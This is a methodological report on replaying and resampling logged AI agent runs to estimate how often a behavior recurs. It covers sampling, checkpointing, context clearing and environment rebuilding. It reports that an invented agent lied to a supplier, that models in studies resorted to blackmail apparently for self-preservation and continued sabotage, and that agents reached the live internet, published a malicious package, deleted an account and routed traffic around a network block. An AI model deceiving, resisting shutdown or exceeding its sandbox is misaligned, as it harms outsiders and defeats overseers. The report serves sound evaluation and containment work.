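# Replaying and resampling logged AI agent runs to estimate how often a behavior recurs

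## What it means to replay an agent run and count outcomes

An AI agent is a language model embedded in software that lets it run commands, send messages, edit files and read the results, often over hundreds of steps with no person intervening. When an agent does something striking in a long run, the log shows only one sequence of events, so investigators can't tell from that alone how likely the behavior was. To estimate this by replaying and resampling, they return the agent to a saved point before the behavior, let it continue from there many times, and count how often the behavior recurs.

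*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. How often such behavior recurs matters in practice, because a developer faces a different problem if nine in ten continuations go the same way than if one in five hundred does.

The example used throughout is invented, including all its figures. A company gives an agent an online shop to run for 30 days, with a budget, an email account, a stock ledger and control over prices. On day 19, while haggling with a supplier, the agent writes that a rival supplier has offered the same goods for less. The log contains no such offer.

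### How an agent produces a run

The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the prompt is converted into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model returns new tokens, which are either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these cycles.

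Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, until the conversation grows too long and the scaffold replaces it with a summary. If the shop's agent works the same way, what it wrote to the supplier on day 12 is still in its input on day 19, verbatim or summarized, and influences what it writes next.

Chance comes in when the model returns its tokens. At each position the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, governs how strongly the draw favors the front-runner:

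p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose one token has a 90% probability at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, the 10% shrinks to about 4%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the more likely token. Many set-ups also exclude unlikely tokens. "Top-p" sampling with a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80%, so the alternative would never be picked, because the first token passes the threshold alone. The odds that an agent does something therefore depend on the model, its scaffold and its sampling settings, and replaying the shop run at another temperature measures the odds for a different agent.

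The environment, meaning everything the agent acts on or hears from, also adds randomness. For example, a supplier may reply today or tomorrow, and a web search may return a different page. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a run formally, treating the two sources of randomness separately. Each action depends on the agent's current state and on decoding noise, and the observation that follows depends on the action and on environment noise. The action and observation both feed into the state from which the next action comes. Setting the temperature to zero removes the decoding noise but not the environment noise.

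### Why one run says little about frequency

The full ordered record of a run, its trajectory, is thus one draw from an enormous set of trajectories that the same starting point could have produced. Changing a single token can change the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went token by token through answers from GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model. At each position they substituted plausible alternatives and sampled the rest of the answer again. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the probability shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that changed an outcome were punctuation marks or spaces.

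A model's response can look decided even when another run of the same prompt is about as likely to give the opposite answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of hiring prompts. On eight prompts that they picked because the answers varied, the model recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. Someone who read only one of those runs would have seen a yes or a no with reasons for it.

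An agent's results vary more on some tasks than on others. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks. It succeeded all eight times on 77 tasks and failed all eight times on 28. On the other 45, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. One run would have fairly represented the agent's results on the 77 tasks, but you can't tell from one run whether a task is one of them.

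The same applies to the lie on day 19. Suppose each run contains a lie with probability p. Seeing one lie rules out p = 0, but it is evidence against very small values of p only if the investigators picked the run without knowing what was in it. They seldom do, and they are reading this run because of the lie. The chance that at least one of N runs contains a lie is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a company that operates 3,000 such shops has a 95% chance of at least one lie even if p is one in a thousand. The same transcript could also have appeared if the agent lied in nearly every shop.

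### From a checkpoint to an estimate

To narrow p down, investigators need more draws. They get them in four steps:

1. Restore a checkpoint, a point in the run from which the agent can start again, along with the state saved there. In the shop this might be the morning of day 19, before the agent writes to the supplier. The part of the trajectory up to that point is the prefix.
2. Fork the run: start n continuations from the checkpoint, each with fresh random draws, and keep the model, the scaffold, the settings and the number of days left as they were.
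3. Have a grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decide whether each continuation contains the behavior. Here the behavior is that the agent tells a supplier of a competing offer that does not exist.
4. Divide the number of continuations that contain it, k, by n.

Shen and colleagues use the same method, but count how often the agent succeeds at its task instead of how often it lies. Their software gives the agent the recorded messages with nothing added, the steps left from its 100-step limit, and a new random seed. The benchmark's own tests then check whether the agent succeeded. They began with eight continuations from each of a series of points along a failed run, then raised the number to 32 around the sharpest drop in the chance of success. They ran an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

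A replay can restart partway through a model's reasoning as well as between tool calls. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning per model that ended in blackmail, cut each at every sentence, sampled 100 continuations from each cut, and used another model to grade them. Sentences in which the model cited its own survival had almost no effect on whether it went on to blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. Someone who read only the transcript could easily have concluded that the survival sentences mattered more.

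*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training methods, includes a short proof that fresh continuations from a restored state give an unbiased estimate. This means that over repeated sampling, the average of k/n equals the true probability from that checkpoint. With few continuations, k/n can still be far from that probability by chance, which is why it needs a confidence interval. The proof allows the choice of checkpoint to depend on the original run, so an investigator can read the log, find the lie and fork just before it. But the investigator must decide what to count before generating the continuations. If they read fifty continuations and then widen the definition of a lie to include a near-miss, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. They should also leave the original run out of the count, because it was selected for containing the lie.

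### Three different rates

The fraction k/n estimates the continuation rate, P(B | h), for a single checkpoint. This is the probability that the behavior B occurs in a continuation from that checkpoint, given the history h up to it. Shen and colleagues define the same quantity for success and track it through a run. Before the agent acts, the history contains only the task, so the quantity is the ordinary pass rate. At the end of the run it is 0 or 1, because the outcome is settled.

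The scenario rate, P(B | x), is the probability that B occurs in a fresh run from the same starting conditions x, which for the shop means day 1 with an empty inbox. The two are connected:

P(B | x) = Σ_h P(h | x) · P(B | h)

Here h ranges over every history that a fresh run might have produced by the morning of day 19, and P(B | h) is 1 for any history that already contains a lie. The scenario rate is an average of the continuation rates for these histories, and the logged prefix supplies only one term in that average.

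That term can be far from the average. Suppose the agent reached day 19 short of cash, facing a supplier who had twice refused a discount, and 4% of fresh runs reach a situation like this. If the agent lies in 60% of continuations from there (the continuation rate) and in 0.5% of all other runs, the scenario rate is 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.005, or about 2.9%.

The gap can also run the other way. Take an agent that writes to a supplier once a day, with a 2% chance of a lie in each message whatever has gone before. Investigators who fork on the morning of day 19 and look only at that day's message will find a lie in 2% of continuations. If they read on to day 30 they will find one in 22%, and in fresh 30-day runs they will find one in 45%. (So the definition of B has to include a time window.)

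He and colleagues complain that work on evaluating agents often conflates such quantities. A test that discards the recorded history and samples a whole new run conditions on different information from one that keeps the history, so it estimates a different quantity. Safety tests show that the results can differ. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7, two models from the developer Anthropic, spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research. Yet Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which the tests for spontaneous sabotage did not reveal.

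AISI also cautions that it tested a limited number of scenarios, which is where the field rate comes in: how often the behavior occurs across the situations that deployed agents meet. If D(x) is the share of deployments that start from conditions x, the field rate is

F = Σ_x D(x) · P(B | x)

If one deployment in a thousand is a shop of this kind, and agents tell the lie nowhere else, F is about 3 in 100,000. Ten million deployments would still produce about 290 lies. Replaying the shop doesn't reveal D, and the mix of situations can dominate the result. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied succeeded in 68% of its runs, but on 105 of the 150 tasks it succeeded either every time or never, so the 68% depends largely on which tasks were in the pool.

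To estimate how often a behavior occurs in the field, investigators have to count it across many logged runs instead of replaying one. Anthropic did something close to this after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet while running cybersecurity evaluations. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. All four came from one partner's evaluations, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. With four cases among millions of transcripts, such incidents were very rare in that pool, but this count doesn't measure how often Claude would do the same if someone ran one of those misconfigured evaluations again.

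Words like "typical" and "rare" are ambiguous unless the writer says which situations they cover. On the first set of invented figures, the lie is typical of the agent in the stand-off, rare for an agent that runs the shop and almost unheard of among agents at large. "One-off" is even more ambiguous. It may mean that the agent, put back where it was on day 19, would nearly always write something else, which only a low continuation rate supports. It may mean that the stand-off was a fluke, in which case the agent could still lie every time it gets into one. Or it may mean only that nobody has found a second case, and how much that tells us depends on how thoroughly they looked.

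### Exact replay and resampling

Programmers have long used "replay" in a stricter sense, to mean a second execution that matches the original. The Linux debugging tool rr was originally built to help with intermittent failures, which do not appear in every run. A developer records runs until the failure happens, then replays that recording until they understand it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains why this works. Processors are mostly deterministic, so the tool can draw a boundary around a computation, record every input that crosses it and every source of randomness inside it, and feed the recorded values back during the second execution. *R2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) applies the idea at the level of a program's functions. During replay, chosen functions return their logged results instead of executing.

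Exact replay produces the same execution every time, so it cannot show how often a behavior recurs. In the shop example, it would feed back the logged model outputs and the supplier's logged emails and arrive at the same lie each time. It is useful for examining a single run closely, such as checking exactly what was in the prompt when the agent wrote the lie.

Resampling has its roots in Monte Carlo simulation. Eckhardt (1987) traces that method to the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who was playing solitaire while convalescing in 1946 and wondered how often a game of Canfield can be won. He couldn't work out the answer with combinatorics, so he considered laying out a hundred games and counting the wins. The following year, John von Neumann worked out how to apply the same idea to neutrons in a fission device. A computer would follow each neutron through its collisions, using random numbers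 to choose the outcome of each one, so that one neutron's history corresponded to one game of solitaire. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, would take about five hours to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each. His simulation needed a known probability for every kind of collision. Investigators studying an agent don't have such probabilities, but they don't need them because they can run the agent itself.

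Estimating a continuation rate requires replaying the run up to the checkpoint and resampling from there. Shen and colleagues re-execute the prefix's recorded commands in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment, and compare every result with the log. They then let the agent sample anew from the checkpoint onward. In the shop example, days 1 to 18 must match the original run, and everything after that must be free to differ. If the prefix changes by chance, investigators measure the rate for a different history. The count is biased toward the original outcome if recorded events carry over into the continuation, for instance if the supplier's old replies arrive regardless of what the agent writes.

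## What must be saved to restart a run from the middle

Restarting the shop's agent from the morning of day 19 requires the log of days 1 to 18, the exact text that the model receives, the counters and files inside the scaffold, and the state of the shop's computers and inbox, because the agent's next message depends on all of them. If one is missing, the restart may fail, which alerts investigators to the problem, or the agent may carry on from a slightly different situation without anyone noticing.

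### The model and its settings

The log must include the exact model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), and the tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 are different models, so a log that records only "Claude Fable" doesn't identify the agent. If a shop's system prompt told the agent to get the lowest price at any cost, a replay without that line tests an agent with different instructions. The email tool's definition might mention that a manager reads all outgoing messages, and leaving that out could change what the agent writes.

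Temperature and top-p belong in the log wherever developers can set them. Anthropic's recent models reject any value other than the default for either setting, according to *Thinking*, a page in the company's developer documentation. Developers can still choose an effort level, which governs how much work the model puts into a response, including how long it reasons. That level belongs in the log too. The server writes it into the prompt, so a replay at another level gives the model a different prompt.

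A log can also record the wrong effort level. On newer OpenAI models, a developer can change the effort partway through a conversation, but the API keeps reporting the level from the original request. Someone who saved only that field might replay a high-effort agent at low effort. "Default" is also a poor log entry because defaults differ between models. For example, GPT-5.6 models see their reasoning from earlier turns by default, but earlier OpenAI models don't unless a developer arranges it.

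Some of the input never appears in the readable text. For long tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends labeling each of the model's messages as either commentary or a final answer. If investigators rebuild the history from the readable text alone, they lose these labels, and the model may treat its earlier commentary as final answers and stop early.

### Why a transcript is often not the prompt

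Suppose the shop's agent searched for rival suppliers on day 12 and found six prices, none lower than what it was already paying. The search result is in the log. On day 19, the agent writes that a rival has offered the same goods for less. Anyone reading the log would conclude that the agent knew this was false.

But those prices may no longer have been in the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that replaces old tool results with placeholder text on the server before the prompt reaches Claude. By default, clearing starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent tool uses. The developer's copy of the conversation stays complete, so the log would show six prices where the model's prompt had only placeholders, and the day-19 message might be a bad guess instead of a deliberate lie. A replay built from the complete log would restore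 the prices and probably lower the rate.

In this case investigators can recover the real prompt if the scaffold saved the clearing rules, including any tools the developer exempted, and the API's report of how many tool results it cleared and how many tokens they contained. The API clears the oldest results first, so investigators can work out which ones were gone.

Summaries are harder to reconstruct. Anthropic's software development kit can have Claude summarize a conversation once it passes a threshold, then replace the entire history with the summary. In the documentation's example, this reduces nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. Developers can assign the summary to a different, cheaper model. Whichever model is used, the summary can vary each time it is generated, so one version might mention that the supplier has twice refused a discount while another leaves that out.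 Investigators need the summary the agent worked from, because a new one would create a different prefix.

Some providers let them save the summary but not read it. OpenAI replaces older context with an encrypted item that it calls "not intended to be human-interpretable", and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item that developers must pass back without reordering or removing anything inside it. A company that saved the item can resume the run but can't check whether the item includes the six prices.

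An encrypted summary may also omit things the agent needs. When a developer explicitly requests a summary from OpenAI, it leaves out any tools the developer added mid-conversation. If investigators don't supply those tools again, the agent resumes without, say, its price-search tool.

### Hidden reasoning and retired models

Many models reason at length before they answer, but logs often lack the reasoning text. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning through its API. A developer gets either a summary that another model wrote or, by default on recent models, an empty field, along with a "signature" that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in session logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

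A run with encrypted reasoning can still be replayed if the scaffold saved the signature and sends it back unchanged. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and restores the original reasoning to the prompt. Investigators outside Anthropic can therefore restart the run between steps and get a sound estimate of how often a behavior recurs, even though they can't read the reasoning. They can't cut the reasoning after each sentence and sample from there, as Macar and colleagues did. That requires the raw text and a way to make the model continue from a half-finished response, and Claude models since version 4.6 reject half-finished responses.

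Even when intact, signatures from four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, are valid only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. OpenAI drops reasoning that moves to another organization. So an outside auditor with a perfect copy of the shop's log would still need to run the replay through the shop's account.

Editing the history can also invalidate the agent's saved reasoning. If investigators change one email from day 12 to see whether it mattered, every later reasoning block fails a check on seven recent Claude models, and the request can end in an error. On GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows the edit and lets the model continue. The agent then has a different email and is missing a week of its own reasoning, so investigators can't tell which of the two changed its behavior. OpenAI reports each removal and the reason for it, so investigators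 should save that report and discard continuations with unexpected removals.

If a replay changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API turns thinking off for that request without returning an error. Investigators who restart a run at such a point should check that the continuations contain reasoning blocks where the original run had them.

Providers also withdraw models. OpenAI, for example, keeps a page that lists deprecated parts of its API and recommended replacements. Once a provider withdraws the model that ran the shop, even a complete log can't yield a continuation rate for that agent. Investigators could run a successor from the same checkpoint, but they would be measuring the successor, which might lack some of the original model's reasoning. Among Claude models, only Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, can read reasoning that either of them produced,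 and OpenAI's models can't reuse reasoning from another model family. A company that finds a troubling run on a hosted model should therefore sample continuations soon, even before it has decided how to grade them. If the model is open-weight, the company can save a copy of the weights and sample later.

### The scaffold

The log should record the version of the scaffold's code, because that code determines what the model sees. The changelog for Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running AI evaluations, includes a fix that keeps long responses from Google's Gemini from being cut off at an output limit. An agent with the same settings could be cut off mid-answer under the old version but finish under the new one.

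Memory files are notes that the agent writes for itself. When Anthropic's context clearing is used with its memory tool, Claude gets a warning as the context nears the clearing threshold, so it can save what it needs to a file. The shop's agent might have saved the six prices that way. If the replay restores the conversation as it stood after clearing but not the notes, the agent won't have the prices.

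Retry counters are easy to overlook because they may never appear in the conversation. Suppose the shop's scaffold lets the agent ask a supplier for a discount three times before it must accept the price, and by day 19 the agent has used two. If the counter restarts at zero, the agent has three attempts left instead of one, so it has less reason to bluff. The same goes for a budget of tokens, steps or money.

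A timer in the agent software can change the prompt. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, an outsider's account of that agent's internals by finisky, reports that after a pause of more than an hour, the software clears old tool results and keeps only the latest turn's reasoning. An investigator who restores a run and waits that long before resuming it could get a different prompt from one who resumes it immediately.

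A checkpoint should also include the state of any running subagents. If investigators take it while a subagent is halfway through a price search and don't save the subagent's state, the main agent may wait forever for the result after the restart. They can avoid this by running the search again, but the second search may find different prices.

### The environment

Files and databases are the simplest part to save, as long as they all come from the same moment. If the stock ledger comes from a midnight backup and the inbox from nine in the morning, the agent will find a delivery confirmation for goods missing from the ledger. It might spend the day investigating the discrepancy and never write to the supplier.

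Running programs hold state that isn't in any file. A background script that checks rivals' prices every hour may keep the latest figures only in memory, so after a restart from disk it will have lost them or won't be running at all. Account balances, permissions and login sessions are also part of the state, and are often stored on someone else's servers. The agent uses the clock to work out how long it has until a supplier's offer expires, so if the restored machine uses today's date, an offer that was open in the original run may appear to have lapsed months ago.

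Messages in transit are the hardest to capture. If a supplier sent an email at 9:11 that reached the shop at 9:20, a checkpoint from 9:14 won't have it in the inbox. Investigators have to take it from later in the log and decide whether to deliver it in the restarted run. This is part of the wider problem that the outside world has changed since the original run.

### What current tools save

Developers built most checkpointing tools to recover from crashes or to start software faster. That explains several defaults that don't suit an investigation.

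Inspect saves the main agent's state, including its messages, and the event history. It also saves chosen folders from the sandbox, the isolated machine in which the agent works. It doesn't save programs in memory, tools that are still running or open network connections. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a developer who writes a custom agent must register every variable that should survive a restart. Its example is a counter of attempts, which would start again from its initial value if it weren't registered.

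Inspect deletes an evaluation's checkpoints once it finishes successfully, unless the option to keep them is turned on. By default, then, a run that crashed can be resumed, but a run in which the agent lied to a supplier and then completed its 30 days has no checkpoint to restart from. Automatic recovery uses the most recent checkpoint, whereas investigators usually want an earlier one, from just before the behavior.

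Some runs can't be restored because of what the agent did. For security reasons, Inspect won't restore a saved folder that contains certain special files, such as a program that runs with its owner's privileges, which an agent might well build in a hacking test. If investigators replay only the runs they can restore, they may leave out the ones with the most aggressive behavior.

LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps and saves the graph's state after each round of execution. To restart, a developer picks an earlier checkpoint. The steps before the checkpoint don't run again, but the later ones do, and LangChain warns that their model calls and requests to outside services may return different results. LangChain calls this "replay", although it is resampling in this report's terms, and uses "fork" for a restart with altered state. By default,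 a whole subgraph counts as a single step, so if the price-search subagent were a subgraph, a developer could restart before or after it but not partway through.

CRIU works one level lower, freezing running Linux programs and writing them to disk with their memory, threads and timers, so a price-checking script would keep its figures. CRIU's *FAQ* says it doesn't save the file system, which users must copy separately. The copy has to match the files as they were at the moment of the freeze. If users leave the programs running after the save, CRIU's documentation warns, those programs may delete files or change their network connections, and a later restore may fail. *What cannot be checkpointed* says CRIU also can't save a program that is using a hardware device or is connected to a real display, which could rule out some agents that operate a browser on a desktop.

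Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can save a snapshot of a machine's memory and the state of its virtual devices, but the user has to copy the disks separately. Network connections may not survive the restore. The restored clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. Operators of an ordinary service have to correct it, but investigators restarting the shop run want it to read day 19.

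Firecracker's documentation describes restoring one snapshot many times as insecure unless users take precautions, because the copies share cryptographic tokens and the seeds from which programs generate random numbers. Shared seeds can also cause a statistical problem. Suppose a program inside the machine plays the supplier and draws the length of each delay at random. With a shared seed, the supplier could take two days to answer in all fifty continuations. The fifty runs would then sample the agent's behavior under only one delay, and the usual confidence interval would be too narrow. If the language model runs inside the snapshot, its token draws could repeat too, whereas a model on a provider's servers gets its randomness there. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to generate random values after each copy starts, and investigators can do the same by giving every continuation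 a new seed.

None of these four tools captures the supplier's mail server or anything that the model's provider does to the prompt on its own machines.

### Three grades of record

How much to save depends on what investigators may later want to know. The storage figures below assume that the shop run has 600 steps, that each step adds 500 tokens of about four bytes each to the history, and that none of the history is cleared or summarized.

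| Record | Questions it can answer | Storage for the 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | What did the agent write? How many logged runs contain the behavior? | About 1.2 MB |
| Exact prompts and configuration | What did the model have in front of it, apart from encrypted parts? How often would its next output contain the lie? | Little more than 1.2 MB if repeated text is stored once; about 360 MB if every prompt is stored in full |
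| Prompts, configuration and full snapshots | How often does the lie occur between the checkpoint and day 30? | About 129 GB of memory files for one snapshot a day, plus disks |

Saving the exact prompts instead of only a transcript costs almost nothing and makes the log much more useful. The model writes the email to the supplier as text, so investigators who have the exact prompt can sample that email 200 times and count the lies without restoring a machine or sending any mail. They need the environment only when the behavior takes several steps to unfold. Storing every prompt in full takes much more space because each one repeats all the earlier ones, so the total size grows with the square of the number of steps.

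The snapshot figure comes from a file listing in the documentation for Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine program. The listing shows a 4.3 GB memory file and a description of the machine's state of about 218 KB. Saving a snapshot of that size at every step would take 2.6 terabytes. Firecracker can save only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, and Inspect by default saves only changed file data, so the actual storage needed depends on how much the machine's memory and files change between snapshots.

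Cost also affects how long providers keep snapshots. Modal's *Snapshots* lists the default retention periods at Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, as 30 days for saved files and 7 days for saved memory. If an auditor reads the day-19 email two weeks after it was sent, the saved files will still be available, but the saved memory will be gone.

Even with a full snapshot of the machine running the shop, the prompts must be saved separately. The model provider can clear or summarize earlier context on its own servers, so the machine may never have held the text the model received.

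### A record of one step

A scaffold could write something like the following when the shop's agent sends its day-19 email. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Position | Run 0417, step 367, day 19, 9:14 shop time |
| Model | Exact model name and API version |
| Settings | Effort high, thinking on, output limit 16,000 tokens, temperature not sent |
| Fixed text | System prompt 7c1e, tool definitions a94b |
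| History sent | Items 1 to 733 |
| Provider's changes | 363 tool results cleared (109,000 tokens), no summary |
| Output | Reasoning block with signature; request to send an email, with its full text |
| Scaffold | Code version 3f9d, memory files 52b0, discount attempts 2 of 3, follow-up timer set for 11:00, no subagents running |
| Budget left | 233 steps, $4,120 |
| Environment | Disk and memory snapshot 0417-367, ledger at entry 1,882 |
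| Mail | Last message delivered: no. 96 |

The short codes are fingerprints (real ones are longer). A program computes each one from a text, and a changed text gets a different code. The scaffold can therefore store the system prompt once and refer to it by its fingerprint at all 600 steps. The record is small because it mostly points to data stored elsewhere, so it is useless if someone deletes that data.

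To restart the run from this point, investigators look up the texts, restore the snapshot, set the counter and timer, and send items 1 to 733 with the same clearing rule. Before they trust any continuation, they compare the provider's report with the log. If the report shows 360 cleared results instead of the 363 in the log, the model received a different prompt, and they need to find out why.

The email from 9:11 is missing from the record because the shop's systems hadn't received it yet. A later step's record will show that it arrived at 9:20, so investigators have to read past the checkpoint to learn what was on its way.

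### Personal data and credentials

A record this complete contains customers' addresses, the supplier's letters and possibly the password to the shop's email account. Memory snapshots are the most sensitive part, because they can include login tokens and passwords that a program had decrypted for use. Firecracker leaves it to users to encrypt snapshot files and control access to them. Inspect encrypts its default backups, but not the plain archives it offers for folders with large, frequently rewritten files.

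Redacting the log conflicts with replaying it. Replacing a customer's name changes the prompt and, on models that check for edits, can also make the agent lose its later reasoning. The name may also appear in encrypted reasoning and summaries, where the company can't find or remove it. The company can keep a redacted copy for reading and the original for replays, let only a few people open the original, and set a date for deleting it.

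Credentials are easier to handle because the model seldom needs to see them. The scaffold can store the email password separately and add it only when it carries out a tool call. OpenAI's automatic summaries handle tool servers that a developer connects in a similar way. The summary keeps the server's label, and the developer supplies the address and credentials again with the next request. If a password is already in a prompt or a snapshot, the company can change it on the real account and leave the old one in the record. The replay then uses the original text, but the old password no longer works outside the replay.

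## Rebuilding the environment, and why replays drift from the original

When a replay restarts the shop's agent from 9:14 on day 19, the agent reads the inbox, looks up prices and writes to the supplier, and each action needs a response. Investigators can return the logged results, restore a snapshot of the shop's machines, simulate responses with a program or another model, or reconnect the agent to the live world. Many replays combine these methods because each fails on different actions.

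Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a tool's result depends on both the agent's action and the state of the environment at that moment. For each step, the log holds the result of only one action in one state, so a continuation that takes a different action or reaches a different state needs a result the log doesn't contain.

### When recorded results run out

Suppose investigators fork the run at 9:14 and answer every tool call from the log. One continuation might go like this:

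| Step | Original run | Continuation | Does the log hold the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the inbox | Reads the inbox | Yes |
| 2 | Looks up the stock of mugs | Looks up the stock of mugs | Yes |
| 3 | Emails the supplier about a cheaper rival offer | Emails the supplier, proposing to double the order | No, because nobody ever answered this email |
| 4 | Reads the inbox and finds that the supplier will match the rival | Reads the inbox | No, although the action is the same |
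| 5 | Pays for 200 mugs, then checks the bank balance | Buys nothing, then checks the bank balance | No, the recorded balance is too low |

The recorded results work until step 3. At that point, the software could return the recorded reply anyway, but the agent would then read that the supplier will match an offer the agent never mentioned. The software could instead return an error, which would lead the agent to conclude that email is down, or it could end the continuation. Steps 4 and 5 are easier to get wrong because the agent's action matches the log exactly, even though the underlying state has changed. Software that looks up results by action alone will return stale ones without warning.

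The continuation's reasoning diverged from the log well before step 3, since a model almost never repeats its reasoning word for word. Recorded results can still be used as long as the agent makes the same tool calls, but it seldom does so for long. If the agent repeats the logged call with a probability of 0.9 at each step, only 12% of continuations are still following the log after 20 steps. Investigators can accept near matches, for instance by treating "mug prices" and "price of mugs" as the same search. This is risky with emails, because a small change in wording may be what they want to study.

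They can't just drop the continuations that diverge from the log, either. The remaining ones are the most like the original run, in which the agent lied, so counting only those would probably overstate how often the agent lies.

None of this matters for behavior that shows up in the next message, because investigators can stop the replay before it needs a reply. Using recorded results can't harm outsiders, since no action reaches them, and it preserves details that other methods tend to lose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues rerun logged OpenAI traffic with a newer model and use another model to simulate the tools. They show the simulator the original run so that it can return identical results for identical calls and reproduce temporary service failures. They note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.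 A replay in which every tool works may therefore produce too little of it.

Showing the simulator the original run can also bias the replay. If the log shows that the original supplier gave in on day 19, the simulated supplier may give in again, even to an agent that hasn't bluffed. Investigators can avoid this by cutting the simulator's copy of the log at the checkpoint, but that also removes the failures recorded later.

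### Restoring, simulating or reconnecting

A restored snapshot runs each command anew, so it can respond to actions the original agent never took. If the agent sorts the stock ledger in a new way or runs a script it has just written, the snapshot returns the true result. For tasks entirely on one machine, like the software repairs that Shen and colleagues studied, investigators need little besides the snapshot.

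Williams and colleagues used this approach for part of the environment in about 120,000 logged runs of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator a container with the code as it was at the time, including files not yet added to version control. When the agent issued a command that needed no network or other outside state, the simulator could run it in the container and return the real output. This works only when the full state of the code survives, so they sampled only runs where it did, and their results may not hold for other runs.

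A snapshot doesn't include the supplier, the bank or the rest of the web. Restoring one can also cause harm, because the machine resumes pending work. The shop's scaffold had set a follow-up timer for 11:00, so fifty restored copies with working email would send the real supplier fifty reminders about a negotiation that ended long ago. Investigators should therefore cut network access before restoring the machine.

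External systems can be simulated. A short program is enough for a system with simple rules, such as a bank that refuses any payment larger than the balance. A language model can respond to almost anything the agent does, including sending an email that nobody anticipated. When Anthropic resampled several steps at a time from its incident transcripts, it used a Claude model to simulate the tool outputs. Simulating a supplier prevents the agent from harming the real one, but all of the supplier's replies are then invented.

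In the shop, an invented search result can change whether a statement is a lie. Suppose the agent searches for rival suppliers again on day 19, and the simulated search invents a cheaper one. If the agent then tells its current supplier about a cheaper offer, it is telling the truth as far as it can know. Investigators have to check each email against the record of the continuation it came from, because a truthful email like this one would look like a lie if checked against the original log.

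Reconnecting the agent to the live world gives it real websites and mail servers, with quirks that no simulator would reproduce. But the world has changed since day 19, and the supplier received the original email long ago. The agent's actions can also affect real people. Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding the exact outside state may be infeasible, but that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is supposed to forecast. As a compromise, they gave their tool simulator read-only access to network services, so that it could see what a request would probably have returned, and a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.

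### Containing side effects

The AISI and Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier show what agents can do with a live connection. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to its technical report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and had turned off the cyber safety classifiers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

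The incidents Anthropic investigated affected outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company.

Replaying such a run on a live connection would be worse than running it once, because investigators restart it repeatedly from a checkpoint just before the harmful behavior. If the shop's agent lies in 60% of continuations, it would send a real supplier about 120 lies over 200 live continuations.

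Telling the agent that it has no internet access does not contain it, as Anthropic's four incidents showed. Blocking internet access from the agent's own machine may not be enough either. One of the models, an internal research model, reached the internet by routing its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack. Before a replay starts, investigators should try to connect to the internet from every machine the agent can reach.

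In the shop, outgoing mail can go to a mailbox the investigators control, and payments to a test account. Read-only web access still needs limits, because a request can carry private data in its address, and opening a link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription. Saved copies of web pages avoid both problems. If the replay needs a page nobody saved, an investigator can fetch it separately and add it to the copies, so the agent never makes the request.

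### Where the environment drifts

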